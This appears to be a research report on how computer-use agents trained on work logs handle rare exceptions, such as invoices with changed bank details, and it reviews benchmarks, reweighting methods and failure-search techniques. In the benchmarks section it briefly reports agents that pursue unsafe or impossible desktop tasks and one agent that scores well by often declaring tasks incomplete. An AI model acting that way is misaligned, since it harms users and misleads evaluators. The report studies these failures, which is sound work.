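
Their offline test, in which a model predicts the next action in 100 held-out demonstrations, also allows a rough comparison by frequency. Clicks and other pointer actions are the most common, while the action that ends the task occurs only once per demonstration.

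| Model | Pointer actions | Typing and keys | Ending the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, no AgentNet training | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B, trained on AgentNet | 81.9% | 66.1% | 55.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent, no AgentNet training | 71.7% | 57.3% | 80.0% |

OpenCUA-32B beat OpenAI's agent at the frequent actions but did clearly worse at the infrequent one, ending tasks. This is consistent with frequency bias, but training on demonstrations still made OpenCUA-32B better than the Qwen model at ending tasks. Deciding that a task is finished also takes more judgement than most clicks, and the test contains only about 100 such decisions.

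The gap between agents trained on demonstrations and general models grows in unfamiliar software. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 tasks in Salesforce, a platform for managing customers. OpenCUA-7B completed 0.67% of them and UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 2.67%, while Claude 4 Sonnet completed 27% using the same kind of screen control. On OSWorld, with the same limit of 50 steps, OpenCUA-7B completed 28.1% and Claude 43.9%. Claude's success rate was therefore about two fifths lower on the Salesforce tasks, while OpenCUA-7B's was close to zero. But OpenCUA-7B is a small model, and a general model of the same size might have done just as badly. The tasks also came from ordinary sales, service and administration work, so the results show how agents perform in unfamiliar software, not on rare cases.

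### Unexpected dialogs and altered screens

Several groups have built tests that interrupt agents. *GUI-Robust* (2025) covers seven categories of anomaly, but it uses recorded screens with one accepted sequence of actions, so an agent can't try another way around the problem. In *D-GARA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used permission requests, battery warnings and update prompts to interrupt agents while they were using Android applications. The interruptions substantially reduced the agents' performance.

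The broadest of these tests is *RealGUINoise*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). It has 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with 42 kinds of disturbance, such as pop-ups that cover a button, slow loading and contradictory labels. Each agent made three attempts at each suitable task on a clean interface and three with a disturbance, each of at most ten steps. A task counted as completed if at least one of the three attempts succeeded. The disturbances lowered the completion rates of all seven agents, with relative drops of 13.8% to 78.6%, and also lowered their overall safety scores.

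The clean and disturbed versions contain the same task, so task difficulty can't explain the drop. Six of the seven agents used GPT-5.5 and the other used Claude Opus 4.8, so much of the variation among them probably comes from the software around the model. None of the agents used a model trained mainly on work logs. The ten-step limit may exaggerate the effect, since closing a pop-up uses a step.

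Agents can also fail more often when a task starts from a different state, even without a pop-up. *WorldGUI* (2025) tested agents on desktop tasks in their standard form and in versions with a changed interface or context. All the agents did substantially worse on the changed versions. The best agent, which used GPT-5.1, completed 45.8% of all tasks, compared with 85.3% for human experts.

Agents trained on demonstrations can be sensitive to much smaller changes. Wang and colleagues ran one of their 7-billion-parameter agents repeatedly on OSWorld, always taking its most likely output. It completed 20.1% of the tasks in a single attempt but 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts, so success on one attempt did not guarantee success on the next. The starting screens were almost identical, with differences as small as the date, though network delays and occasional CAPTCHAs also varied between attempts.

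These disturbances only partly resemble office exceptions. A pop-up interrupts the clerk's work but doesn't change whether she should pay the invoice. Changed bank details do change the correct outcome, though the screen may look normal.

### Requests the agent should not complete

Impossible requests are closer to the rare cases this report covers, because the right response is to stop. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) tested models on 564 instructions to find something on a screen, 54 of which named something that wasn't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.9% of these impossible instructions. JEDI-7B, a small model trained to locate targets, refused 7.4%, and some models refused none. The best method in the paper refused 78.0%, while another version refused 68.5% but wrongly rejected only 3.3% of the valid instructions.

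Results are similar for whole tasks. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a test of professional work across applications, GPT-5.2 recognised only 25% of the impossible tasks. Another agent, UiPath, scored well on them because it often declared tasks incomplete, but it did poorly on the possible ones. An agent's score on impossible tasks therefore means little without its score on possible ones.

Agents that call software functions directly have the same problem. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) made tasks impossible by removing a tool that the agent needed. The best of nine models still carried on with 23.5% of them, and agents that carried on often used two to five times as much text as they would have if they had stopped early. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine leading models on 90 desktop tasks that were unsafe, unreliable or impossible to complete as requested. The models often pursued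 the goal anyway, and instructions to reflect first helped only a little. Smaller models seemed safer only because they often lacked the skill to get far enough to cause harm.

Most of the models in these studies are general-purpose models whose training data is undisclosed. The results show that agents are poor at stopping when they should, which fits the scarcity of abandoned tasks in demonstrations, but they don't show that this scarcity is the cause. Developers also train models to be helpful, which may make them less likely to stop.

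### Business rules with exceptions

Some newer tests closely resemble the invoice problem. In *LatentRiskBench* (2026), the same final action can follow company policy in one case and break it in another, depending on earlier approvals and records. To recognise a violation, an agent has to work out the state of the whole case rather than rely on the last screen alone, as the clerk does when she checks an invoice against the supplier's file.

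*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) covers nine areas of business, with tasks such as refunds, money transfers and deleting records. The simulated system rejects actions that break its rules, and a careless agent can damage other customers' records. The rules are fixed, but a simulated customer responds to what the agent says, so each attempt can go differently. The benchmark also reports how often an agent succeeds in three out of three attempts, because agents with the same average score can fail at different tasks.

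The 507 cases in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) come from real companies' confidential collections of support and operations work. Requests may leave out necessary information, and the right action can depend on policy, approval or the current state of a related record. The paper doesn't claim that the cases are a representative sample of business work. A score on them can therefore show whether an agent handles these conditions, but not how often they arise in a particular department or whether the agent fails more on the rarest ones.

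### The missing experiment

A brief search of research papers in October 2026 for agent results broken down by training frequency found no direct test of whether computer-use agents fail more often on rare cases. The search did not cover company reports or news, so such a test may exist. It would involve training an agent on a log of real work, then reporting its success at each kind of case, how often that kind occurred in the log, and how serious a mistake would be. *GUI-360°* (2025) presents 13,750 trajectories from Word, Excel and PowerPoint and claims that their variety encourages agents to handle less common tasks. This is an expectation that only success rates for those tasks could confirm.

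Researchers have tried parts of this experiment in other settings. Parekh and colleagues varied how often a simulated robot saw each behaviour, and Huang and colleagues varied the frequency of invented tasks in text. The next section describes a robot experiment with a longer tail. In the accounts department, developers could train copies of one model on the same log with 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 examples of the telephone check. Since the check is equally difficult in every version, any clear rise in success would come from the number of examples. If success stayed low even with 1,000 examples, the more likely cause would be a difficult decision or a missing cue.

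The same design could show whether the model keeps what it learned in pretraining. The developers would also test the original model, before any training on the log. If the original model verified new account numbers and the copy trained without examples of this check did not, then training on ordinary invoices had suppressed the check.

The test set would need a much higher share of exceptions than normal work contains. Testing an agent on about 100 invoices with changed details would measure its success rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Finding that many in normal work would require collecting 200,000 invoices.

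Weighting mistakes by their cost could change which agent looks better. Suppose 20,000 invoices include ten with changed details, one of them forged. An ordinary mistake costs 5 dollars, and paying the forged invoice costs 20,000. One agent handles 99.5% of ordinary invoices correctly but never verifies changed details, so its mistakes cost about 20,500 dollars. Another handles 97% of ordinary invoices correctly and verifies changed details 90% of the time, so its expected cost is about 5,000 dollars. A benchmark that counted every invoice equally would still rank the first agent higher, at 99.5% to 97%.

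## Can reweighting the existing records solve the problem?

If an agent mishandles exceptions that are in its training log, the developer can make those records count for more in training. *Reweighting* multiplies a record's penalty in the training loss by a chosen weight, and *resampling* draws the record more often. Both methods use only existing records, which saves the expense of making new ones but means that neither can help with a kind of case that the log lacks.

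### Drawing rare cases more often

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, use a common formula for resampling. If a log contains nⱼ records of kind j, the probability of drawing that kind is

pⱼ = nⱼ^q / Σᵢ nᵢ^q

The sum covers every kind i, and the developer chooses q between 0 and 1. Training draws each kind in proportion to its frequency in the log when q = 1, and draws all kinds equally often when q = 0.

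Suppose the clerk's log has 10,000 invoices, five of them with changed bank details, and the developer sorts them into just two kinds.

| q | Share of draws with changed details | Weight of each one, relative to an ordinary invoice | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.33% | 7 | 9,840 |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 45 | 5,220 |
| 0.25 | 13% | 299 | 290 |
| 0 | 50% | 1,999 | 20 |

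The *effective sample size* is

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of record i. It is the number of equally weighted records that would give an average with the same random error, provided that the records all vary to about the same degree. At q = 0, each of the five exceptions has a weight of 0.1 and each ordinary invoice about 0.00005. The weights add up to 1 and their squares to about 0.05, so the effective sample size is 1/0.05, or 20.

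The agent can still learn ordinary work from the ordinary invoices. The figure is so low because half the loss now depends on five invoices. A network can bring that half close to zero by memorising the five suppliers' names or logos, and the training loss would then look excellent even though the agent had learned nothing about account numbers. The developer could test for this by holding back some exceptions, but holding back two would leave only three for training.

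Giving rare examples extra weight helps when the agent has enough of them but learns from them too slowly. Sampling rare and common examples at equal rates removes nearly all of the extra updates that rare behaviour otherwise needs, as described in the second section.

Parekh and colleagues note that resampling and reweighting are equivalent in theory, but can behave differently during training. A network learns from small batches of records. With reweighting at the q = 0 level and batches of 100 invoices, only about one batch in 20 would contain an exception, and that exception would cause a sudden large update because it would count 1,999 times as much as an ordinary invoice. Resampling avoids these large updates, but it would repeat each of the five exceptions about ten times in every batch.

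If the screen does not show why the clerk made a call, extra weight makes the agent call more often without making it choose better. Suppose a fraction p of identical-looking invoices led to a call, and each of those counts w times as much as the others. The best cloned policy then calls with probability

w · p / (w · p + 1 − p)

When p is 0.0005 and w is 1,999, this equals one half. An agent that samples its actions would call about half of all suppliers and still miss half of the invoices that needed a call.

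### Weighting by cost

Resampling by frequency gives rare cases more weight even if mishandling them does little harm. In the third section's example of 100 rare kinds of exception, only forged invoices were expensive to mishandle. Sampling every kind equally would give forgeries about 1% of the draws, the same share as credit notes or any other harmless exception.

A developer who wants the loss to reflect damage can weight each recorded step by the cost of getting it wrong, cᵢ:

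L(θ) = −(1/Σᵢ cᵢ) · Σᵢ cᵢ · log π(aᵢ | hᵢ; θ)

A kind of case that makes up a share ρₖ of the records and costs cₖ per mistake then has a share of the loss equal to

ρₖ · cₖ / Σⱼ ρⱼ · cⱼ

This formula accounts for both frequency and cost. Suppose an ordinary slip costs 5 dollars and one in ten invoices with changed details is forged. Skipping the check on an invoice with changed details then costs 2,000 dollars on average, so those invoices would account for about a sixth of the loss, and the effective sample size would be about 180. If the developer charged the full 20,000 dollars to every skipped check, those invoices would account for two thirds of the loss, and the effective sample size would fall to 11. Cost weighting gives more weight to the mistakes that do the most damage, but it can depend even more heavily on the same five invoices.

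This objective still ignores which mistake the agent makes. A needless call costs a few minutes, while a payment to a forger costs 20,000 dollars. Expected cost takes account of the difference:

J(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | hᵢ; θ) · C(a, hᵢ)

Here C(a, hᵢ) is the cost of taking action a in situation hᵢ, and the inner sum covers every action the agent might take. To use this formula, someone has to assign costs to actions that the clerk never took, and a work log doesn't contain those costs. The amount of a payment and whether the company can reverse it might serve as rough substitutes.

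### Weighting by what the policy has yet to learn

Weights can also depend on how well the policy is learning each behaviour. The simplest scheme Parekh and colleagues consider gives all K behaviours the same weight:

L(θ) = (1/K) · Σₖ Lₖ(θ)

If K behaviours are weighted equally, none can have a loss greater than K times the total loss. With two behaviours and a total loss of 0.01, the limit for each is 0.02, whereas ordinary training allowed a loss of 20 on changed bank details.

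Equal weights don't produce equal skill if one behaviour is harder to learn than another. Parekh and colleagues compare throwing a ball at a moving target with dropping it into a large bin. A robot may learn to drop the ball in the bin long before it can hit the target, and further training may only make it overfit to the bin task. They suggest that overfitting also explains why repeating demonstrations did not work for blocks on the right of the table, where a switch often blocked the arm and the policy needed more varied examples.

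*Group distributionally robust optimisation* adjusts the weights during training. It looks for a policy that does as well as possible on whichever group of records is going worst, measured against a reference:

min over θ, max over α, of Σₖ αₖ · (Lₖ(θ) − Lₖʳᵉᶠ)

The weights αₖ add up to 1, and Lₖʳᵉᶠ is the loss of a reference policy on group k. Training repeatedly raises the weights of the groups where the policy's loss most exceeds the reference loss, then improves the policy with the new weights. *Re-Mix* (2024) applied this method to large robot datasets and kept only the average group weights, which developers can then use to train a different or larger policy.

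*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives a small example of why the reference matters. One group of demonstrations is so noisy that no policy can get its loss below 0.90, and both the policy and the reference already have that loss. On another group, the policy has a loss of 0.60 and the reference 0.50, and the lowest possible loss is 0.20. Weighting by loss alone would put all the weight on the noisy group, where the policy can't improve, while weighting by the gap between the policy's loss and the reference's puts it all on the second group, where the policy can still learn.

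One study used a small network with 15 million trainable parameters to find weights for 9,500 real robot recordings, then trained larger policies with those weights. Compared with uniform mixing, which gives every group the same weight, the learned weights raised average success from 68.4% to 76.2% and success on the worst group from 51.4% to 68.5%. Without the reference, average success was 3.8 percentage points lower and success on the worst group was 14.3 points lower. The method also needed a term that discourages extreme weights, because otherwise the weights concentrated on a few noisy groups.

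Parekh and colleagues tested *Re-Mix* in their simulated tabletop. When moving the sliding door was the scarce behaviour, *Re-Mix* made the policy much better at the door than either plain training or a balanced dataset did, but the policy got worse at the drawer. When they added poor demonstrations, which made up a third of the data, *Re-Mix* lowered success on all five behaviours, significantly on all but the drawer. In a similar dataset for lifting blocks, it raised the weight of the poor demonstrations from 33% to 53%.

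To get a better reference, their own method estimates the lowest loss the policy could reach on each behaviour. It starts with a set of weights over all the data, takes one training step, and measures the loss on one behaviour. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered that loss. This calculation, called a *meta-gradient*, shows which records help with the behaviour, including records of other behaviours. The method adjusts the weights, repeats the process until they settle, and uses the resulting loss as the reference.

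This *meta-gradient* method reduced the weight of the poor lifting demonstrations to 6%. The resulting policy lifted blocks significantly better than one trained with *Re-Mix* for two of the three positions, and better than one trained with all references set to zero for all three. The methods did not differ significantly on the drawer and door. Without poor demonstrations, the method improved on plain training for every behaviour in both tasks.

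The reason the method works is less clear. The lowest losses it estimated for lifting were 1.5 for good demonstrations and 1.9 for poor ones, while the *Re-Mix* reference policy had already reached 0.9 and 0.5. If both sets of figures are on the same scale, the estimates can't be true minimums. Parekh and colleagues also report that learned weights still performed worse than weights chosen by hand.

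All these methods need someone to sort the records into groups first. In the accounts department, a group called "changed bank details" would solve much of the problem of finding the exceptions. If the log has only broad groups, such as one for each clerk, the five telephone checks barely affect the group averages. Parekh and colleagues also point out that a low training loss doesn't guarantee success at the task, because some tasks need more precision than others. Throwing a ball at a target, for example, requires far more precision than dropping one into a bin.

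### Ten robot tasks with a long tail

Zhu and colleagues tested resampling on a dataset with a much longer tail. They chose ten robot-arm tasks from the simulated environment LIBERO, such as placing a bowl on a plate or a wine bottle on a rack. Their full training set had between 38 and 47 demonstrations of each task. Their long-tailed set had 46 demonstrations of the most common task, 28 of the next, and progressively fewer of the rest, down to five. They trained copies of MiniVLA, a small robot policy that follows written instructions, and tested each task 30 times for each of three random seeds.

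Average success was 52% with the full set and 26.5% with the long-tailed one. It fell from 74% to 54% for the three most common tasks and from 43% to 15% for the other seven. Task 7, putting a bowl on top of a cabinet, had 47 demonstrations in the full set and eight in the long-tailed one. Its success rate fell from 52.2% to zero.

These results do not isolate the effect of imbalance, because the full set had 435 demonstrations and the long-tailed set had 154. The most common task had 46 demonstrations in both sets, so its share of the data rose from 11% to 30%, yet its success rate fell from 78.9% to 56.7%. The policy trained on the long-tailed set may have done worse because it had fewer demonstrations of related tasks to learn from. It also had about a third as many updates, if both policies made the same number of passes through their data. A balanced set of 154 demonstrations, about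 15 per task, would have separated the effect of imbalance from that of having less data.

The resampling test is cleaner because it used the same 154 demonstrations throughout.

| Sampling | Average success |
|---|---|
| As in the data (q = 1) | 26.5% |
| q = 0.75 | 25.1% |
| q = 0.5 | 25.1% |
| q = 0.25 | 27.1% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. At q = 0.25, the rarest task's share of the draws rose from 3.2% to 7.9%, close to the 10% that equal sampling would give it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that repeating demonstrations doesn't add the variety a policy needs. Parekh and colleagues had more success with repetition, but their scarce behaviours had nine or ten demonstrations and needed at most three times the weight to catch up with the others.

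To find out what the policy lacked, Zhu and colleagues divided each attempt into reaching the object and everything after that. On the seven tail tasks, the policy trained on the long-tailed set was about four times as likely to fail to reach the object as the one trained on the full set, but only about 1.6 times as likely to fail afterwards. In task 7, the arm failed to reach the bowl in 93% of attempts.

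They fill in the missing movements using demonstrations of common tasks. They extract the part of a common demonstration where the arm approaches its target, replace the target with an object from a rare task, and render the scene again. The new clip's instruction is to approach that object. They also rewrite each original instruction in two parts, the first of which tells the robot to approach the object. With both changes, average success rose to 36.1%, compared with 26.9% with only the new clips and 26.0% with only the new wording. Success on the common tasks improved too.

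The 36.1% came from adding six clips per task. Three clips gave 28.8% and nine gave 32.0%, so the benefit depended on the number of clips. On a real robot arm, with four to 20 demonstrations for each of six tasks, the method raised average success from 39.1% to 54.1%.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, found a smaller benefit from borrowing movements. They trained MiniVLA on the same ten-task benchmark. With the long-tailed set, it scored 40.8% without any remedy and 44.8% with borrowed movements. Their baseline was 14 points higher than the one Zhu and colleagues measured. That difference is larger than the improvement either team found.

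Chen and colleagues also tested how a policy behaves when it has few examples of a task. They placed one object to the left of a container and another to the right, and gave the policy up to 20 times as many demonstrations for one as for the other. When the instruction named the rare object, the robot arm sometimes moved first towards the common one, and it did so more often as the imbalance grew. Hiding relevant parts of the image strengthened this tendency. They suggest that a policy without enough visual evidence falls back on its most familiar actions.

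Their remedy gives extra weight to the evidence in the image. During training, the policy also receives a copy of each image with the most relevant tenth hidden. An additional loss rewards predictions that depend on the hidden part, with full weight for the rarest task and none for the most common. Average success rose to 53.0%, close to the 57.2% their policy achieved with the full dataset. Frequency weights may therefore work better when they make a policy rely on the relevant evidence than when they only repeat the same examples.

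Borrowing would work less well for the telephone check. Clerks open supplier contact pages for ordinary reasons, so an agent could learn that part from common invoices. But common invoices don't show when a new account number calls for a check.

### Weighting moments when the action changes

Giving a whole trajectory extra weight emphasises the decision to call, but it also emphasises steps the agent already does well, such as opening the invoice and typing the amount.

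In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) weight individual moments instead, to address the copycat problem from the second section. They reason that copying gets a lower training error than the best real policy whenever the expert changes course less often than that policy makes errors. Putting extra weight on the changes raises the training error of copying.

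They find these moments automatically. As in the earlier test for copying, a small network ψ predicts the expert's action aₜ from past actions alone. Its error at time t is

eₜ = (ψ(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …) − aₜ)²

A large error means the past did not explain the action, so something in the situation probably did. Training then gives these moments more weight. In one version, every moment whose error is above a chosen threshold gets the same extra weight.

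They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 100 hours of demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of test drives completed with and without the car's speed in the policy's input.

| Training method | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Several images, no weighting | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Several images, extra weight on changes of action | 43.4 | 36.8 |
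| Several images, extra weight on rare actions | 20.3 | 14.7 |
| Several images, extra weight on the policy's own large errors | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Giving more weight to moments when the action changed helped in both tests, although when the speed was provided it did no better than using the latest image alone. Giving more weight to rare actions, the standard remedy for imbalance, did worse than no weighting. Hard braking may be rare, but a rare action isn't necessarily a response to something important.

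Wen and colleagues also report that if the weights are too steep, the policy neglects ordinary driving and sometimes fails to stay in its lane. They add that the method could give high weights to wrong labels, because past actions don't predict those either, although they did not see this happen. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) later addressed copying by changing the design of the network, and reports better results than earlier methods in CARLA and in simulated robots.

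Reweighting work logs by prediction error is attractive because nobody has to list the exceptions in advance. When a clerk opens a supplier's contact page instead of approving the payment as usual, a network that sees only her past actions would predict that step poorly, so the step would gain weight. But the network would predict a misclick or a pause to answer an unrelated email just as poorly. If she calls the supplier on a desk phone and then approves the payment as usual, the recorded actions contain nothing unusual.

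### Which categories to balance in computer-use data

Jung and colleagues compared ways of choosing training data for a computer-use agent. They made four selections from a pool of 111,862 generated trajectories and trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on each for about 700 steps. To balance a selection, they took trajectories from each category in turn.

| Selection | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| Balanced by combination of applications | 30.9% |
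| No balancing | 27.3% |
| Balanced by application combination, then by set of actions | 25.5% |
| Balanced by set of actions | 24.9% |

The model completed 26.3% before this training. Balancing by application combination therefore helped, while balancing by the actions in a trajectory did worse than no balancing. OSWorld has only 369 tasks, so a gap of 3.6 percentage points between single training runs may be partly luck. OSWorld also includes many tasks that involve several applications, and balancing by combination gives such tasks more weight. The result still suggests that the choice of category matters as much as the decision to balance. Jung and colleagues also went beyond reweighting by using rare combinations as models for generating new tasks.

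Other developers balance or weight the data differently. *UI-Mate* samples evenly across applications, capability levels and task lengths. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) combines data on frequent tasks with data on unusual requests and corrected errors. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives extra weight to the parts of the output that specify the action and its screen position, because long written reasoning can make an agent less accurate at finding its target.

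*RISK* (2025), which trains agents for risk management in online commerce, comes closer to weighting by importance. It gives more weight to the later steps of a task, on the grounds that they decide whether the task succeeds. Weighting them too heavily lowered performance, possibly because the agent neglected the earlier steps. But how late a step comes does not always reflect how much it matters. The clerk, for example, has to notice the new account number before she reaches the payment.

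None of these categories reflects how serious a mistake would be. An invoice with changed bank details uses the same email program and payment system as any other, and an agent that skips the check makes the same clicks and keystrokes as it would for an ordinary payment. Balancing by application would therefore give the five exceptions no extra weight. The developer could create a category for payments to accounts that are not on file, but only after someone realised that these payments need different treatment.

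## How can missing cases be found and coverage measured?

The company can find kinds of case that need different treatment by searching the log, asking people who know the work, or testing the agent until it fails. The company then has to decide how many tests would show that the agent handles each kind well.

### Small groups in the log

The easiest way to search is to group recorded trajectories by some feature and list the smallest groups. In their pool of 111,862 trajectories, Jung and colleagues found 2,065 whose combination of applications occurred at most three times. They then collected 353 trajectories on new tasks modelled on these. The new trajectories involved 3.3 applications on average, compared with 2.0 in the full training set.

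The choice of feature matters as much here as it does for balancing. Grouping by application would again miss invoices with changed bank details. Grouping by sequence of steps would separate the telephone checks from ordinary payments, but a limit of three would still leave the checks out, because a log of 20,000 invoices contains about ten of them.

A higher limit would include them along with many mistakes. A misclick, a clerk breaking the rules and a valid exception can all produce a rare sequence, and training on the whole list would teach the agent all three, so someone who knows the work has to review the list first. Reviewing 2,065 trajectories at two minutes each would take about 69 hours.

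The data that developers discard is another good place to look for missing cases. For *GUI-360°*, the developers built 66 document templates, which they say support about 95% of typical requests, and discarded any request that fitted none of them. A language model then rejected 24.7% of 79,075 candidate tasks. In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, the most common reason was that the task needed another program. The clerk's check would be rejected for the same reason, since it involves an email, the supplier's file and the payment system. Excluding such tasks makes sense for a dataset about single applications, but the rejected requests also provide a list of unusual work.

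### Incident records and interviews

Searching the log can't reveal unrecorded cases, but the company may have evidence of them elsewhere. Its incident register lists past losses and complaints, but may omit a forgery that a clerk stopped with a telephone call and never reported. Audits can uncover mistakes that nobody noticed at the time, but an audit of 60 random invoices has only a 3% chance of including one with changed bank details. Written procedures may cover exceptions that have never happened, but they leave out the staff's unwritten habits.

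Interviews can fill some of these gaps. A clerk asked to list every exception may not remember them all, so an interviewer can ask about particular incidents instead, such as the last time she refused to make a payment, and then ask what she noticed first, what else she considered, and what would have happened if she had paid. Her answers can show which cue decided the matter and what the consequences of a mistake would have been, which the log often lacks. But people remember recent and dramatic incidents best, and a clerk can't describe an exception she has never recognised.

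Comparing two lists gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of exception are missing from both. Suppose the incident register contains 20 kinds and the interviews produce 25, with 10 on both lists. The register contains 40% of the kinds from the interviews. If it also contains 40% of all kinds, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 35, so 15 are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a kind more likely to be on the other. Dramatic incidents tend to appear on both, so the true total is probably higher than 50. Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, this comparison can reveal gaps in what the recorder captures.

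### Cases that the model finds unusual

The agent can help an expert decide which cases to review. In *active learning*, a model ranks unlabelled cases, usually starting with those it is least certain about, and an expert labels the top ones. The ranking might use the spread of the model's probabilities, the disagreement between several copies of the model, or a *novelty score*, which measures how far a case is from anything in the training data.

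Active learning works well when the agent is unsure, but it can miss cases where the agent is confidently wrong. If a policy has learned to ignore account numbers, it is as confident about an invoice with a changed account number as about any other, so that invoice gets no priority for review. Training several copies on the same log may not help, because they can all learn the same habit. Disagreement with a different model is a more promising signal. For example, a general model trained on text about invoice fraud may choose to call the supplier when the policy would pay.

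Novelty scores have a different weakness, because the size of a visual change may not reflect how serious it is. A harmless new logo may make an invoice look very different from earlier ones, while a serious change, such as a new account number, alters only a few digits. Suppose a score flags nine of the ten invoices with changed details in a log of 20,000, along with 1% of the ordinary ones. An expert would have to review about 209 invoices to find the nine. That is reasonable for a single search, but so many false alarms would be a burden in live use. Research on automated vehicles faces a similar trade-off. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing predictors of dangerous moments tend to be too cautious or to miss some of them.

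Comparing the agent's choices with a person's can also reveal missing cases. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) mentions Tesla's idea of *shadow mode*, which looks for rare events by comparing human driving with automated driving, although Liu and Feng found no published details. In the accounts department, the agent could choose an action for each invoice without carrying it out, while the clerk did the real work. If she opened the supplier's contact page when the agent would have paid, the software would flag the invoice. The software would still miss any check she made on her desk phone.

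### Searching a simulator for failures

Waiting for exceptions to occur is slow, so researchers in aviation and driving search for failures in simulators. In *adaptive stress testing*, a program controls the system's surroundings and learns to make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The program looked for disturbances that would lead to a near mid-air collision between two or three simulated aircraft.

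Failures alone are not very informative, because a sufficiently unlikely event can defeat almost any system. An oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment, for example. The search therefore looks for the most likely way to fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here sₜ is the state of the simulation at time t, aₜ is what the surroundings do then, E is the set of states that count as failures, and P is the probability of the whole sequence. A reinforcement learning program tries many sequences and earns more reward for likely ones that end in failure. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a reward that penalises attempts that don't end in failure and can rank them, for instance by how close they came to failure. It also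 uses experts' knowledge of critical states to guide the search, and interviews with clerks could guide a search in a similar way.

Lee and colleagues also developed a version that looks for cases where a new system fails and an older one does not. In the accounts department, it could look for invoices that the agent trained on the log would pay but the original model would verify.

Even a long search that finds no failures can't prove that none exist. Finding the most likely failure also doesn't show how often the system fails overall.

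### Importance sampling and the curse of rarity

*Importance sampling* can estimate how often failures occur without waiting for rare cases to arise naturally. Testers draw difficult cases more often than they occur in real work, then give each failure less weight to compensate:

p̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[xᵢ ∈ E] · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

p̂ is the estimated failure rate, n is the number of tests, and xᵢ is everything that happened in test i. 1[xᵢ ∈ E] is 1 if the test ended in failure and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of xᵢ occurring in real work, and Q(xᵢ) is its probability under the testers' sampling scheme.

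Suppose testers run 1,000 invoices, half of them with changed bank details, and the agent skips the telephone check on 100 of those 500. Changed details occur in 0.05% of real invoices and 50% of the tests, so each failure has a weight of 0.0005/0.5, or 0.001. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.001/1,000, which is one skipped check per 10,000 invoices. Testers who sampled real invoices at random would need about 1.1 million of them for an equally precise estimate.

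The estimate becomes unreliable if the testers rarely draw some of the cases that cause failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this under-coverage. Suppose another exception causes one failure per 10,000 real invoices, but the sampling scheme draws it only once in a million tests. A thousand tests will almost certainly miss it and leave it out of the estimate. If it appears once, its weight of 100 will raise the estimated failure rate by ten percentage points.

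Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events without designing a separate sampling scheme. They let the model generate many outputs in its usual way, and periodically shift computation to the unfinished outputs that seem most likely to lead to the rare event. This made estimation more efficient in their safety-related tests. The method still depends on recognising promising outputs before they are finished, which they do using the model's internal representations.

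Liu and Feng call the underlying difficulty the *curse of rarity*. Most driving data contains very little information about dangerous events, and such events can arise in many ways. Making a system safer also makes its failures rarer, which leaves less to learn from.

Liu and Feng derive how this rarity affects training. Suppose rare events make up a fraction ρ of the records, and the ordinary records have no consistent effect on the network but still add random noise. If the size of a record's effect doesn't depend on whether it is rare, training signals computed from all the records have at least 1/ρ times the variance of signals computed from the rare ones alone. For changed bank details, 1/ρ is 2,000. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. They report that ordinary cases in driving often outnumber dangerous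 ones by more than a million to one, while existing remedies usually handle imbalances of less than a thousand to one.

Importance sampling also becomes less efficient as scenarios grow more complex. In an earlier preprint, Liu and Feng (2022) note that its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most driving tests of this type cover short scenes with few other road users. An office task with twenty steps and several applications could have the same problem.

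### What does not carry over to office work

Driving researchers can build simulators from known physics and measured traffic. A copy of the payment system can reproduce the screens, but someone has to invent how the suppliers, banks and forgers behave, and nobody has measured how likely each of their actions is. The probability P would often be a guess, which makes both the search for the most likely failure and the weights in importance sampling less reliable.

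Failure is also harder to define in computer work than in driving, where *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) gives collisions and near misses as examples. Even in driving, correct behaviour can be debatable. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. That paper instead estimates how often a continuous measure of safety falls below a threshold. Invoice processing has no obvious equivalent. If a supplier really has changed banks, the final payment looks the same whether or not the agent checked the new details.

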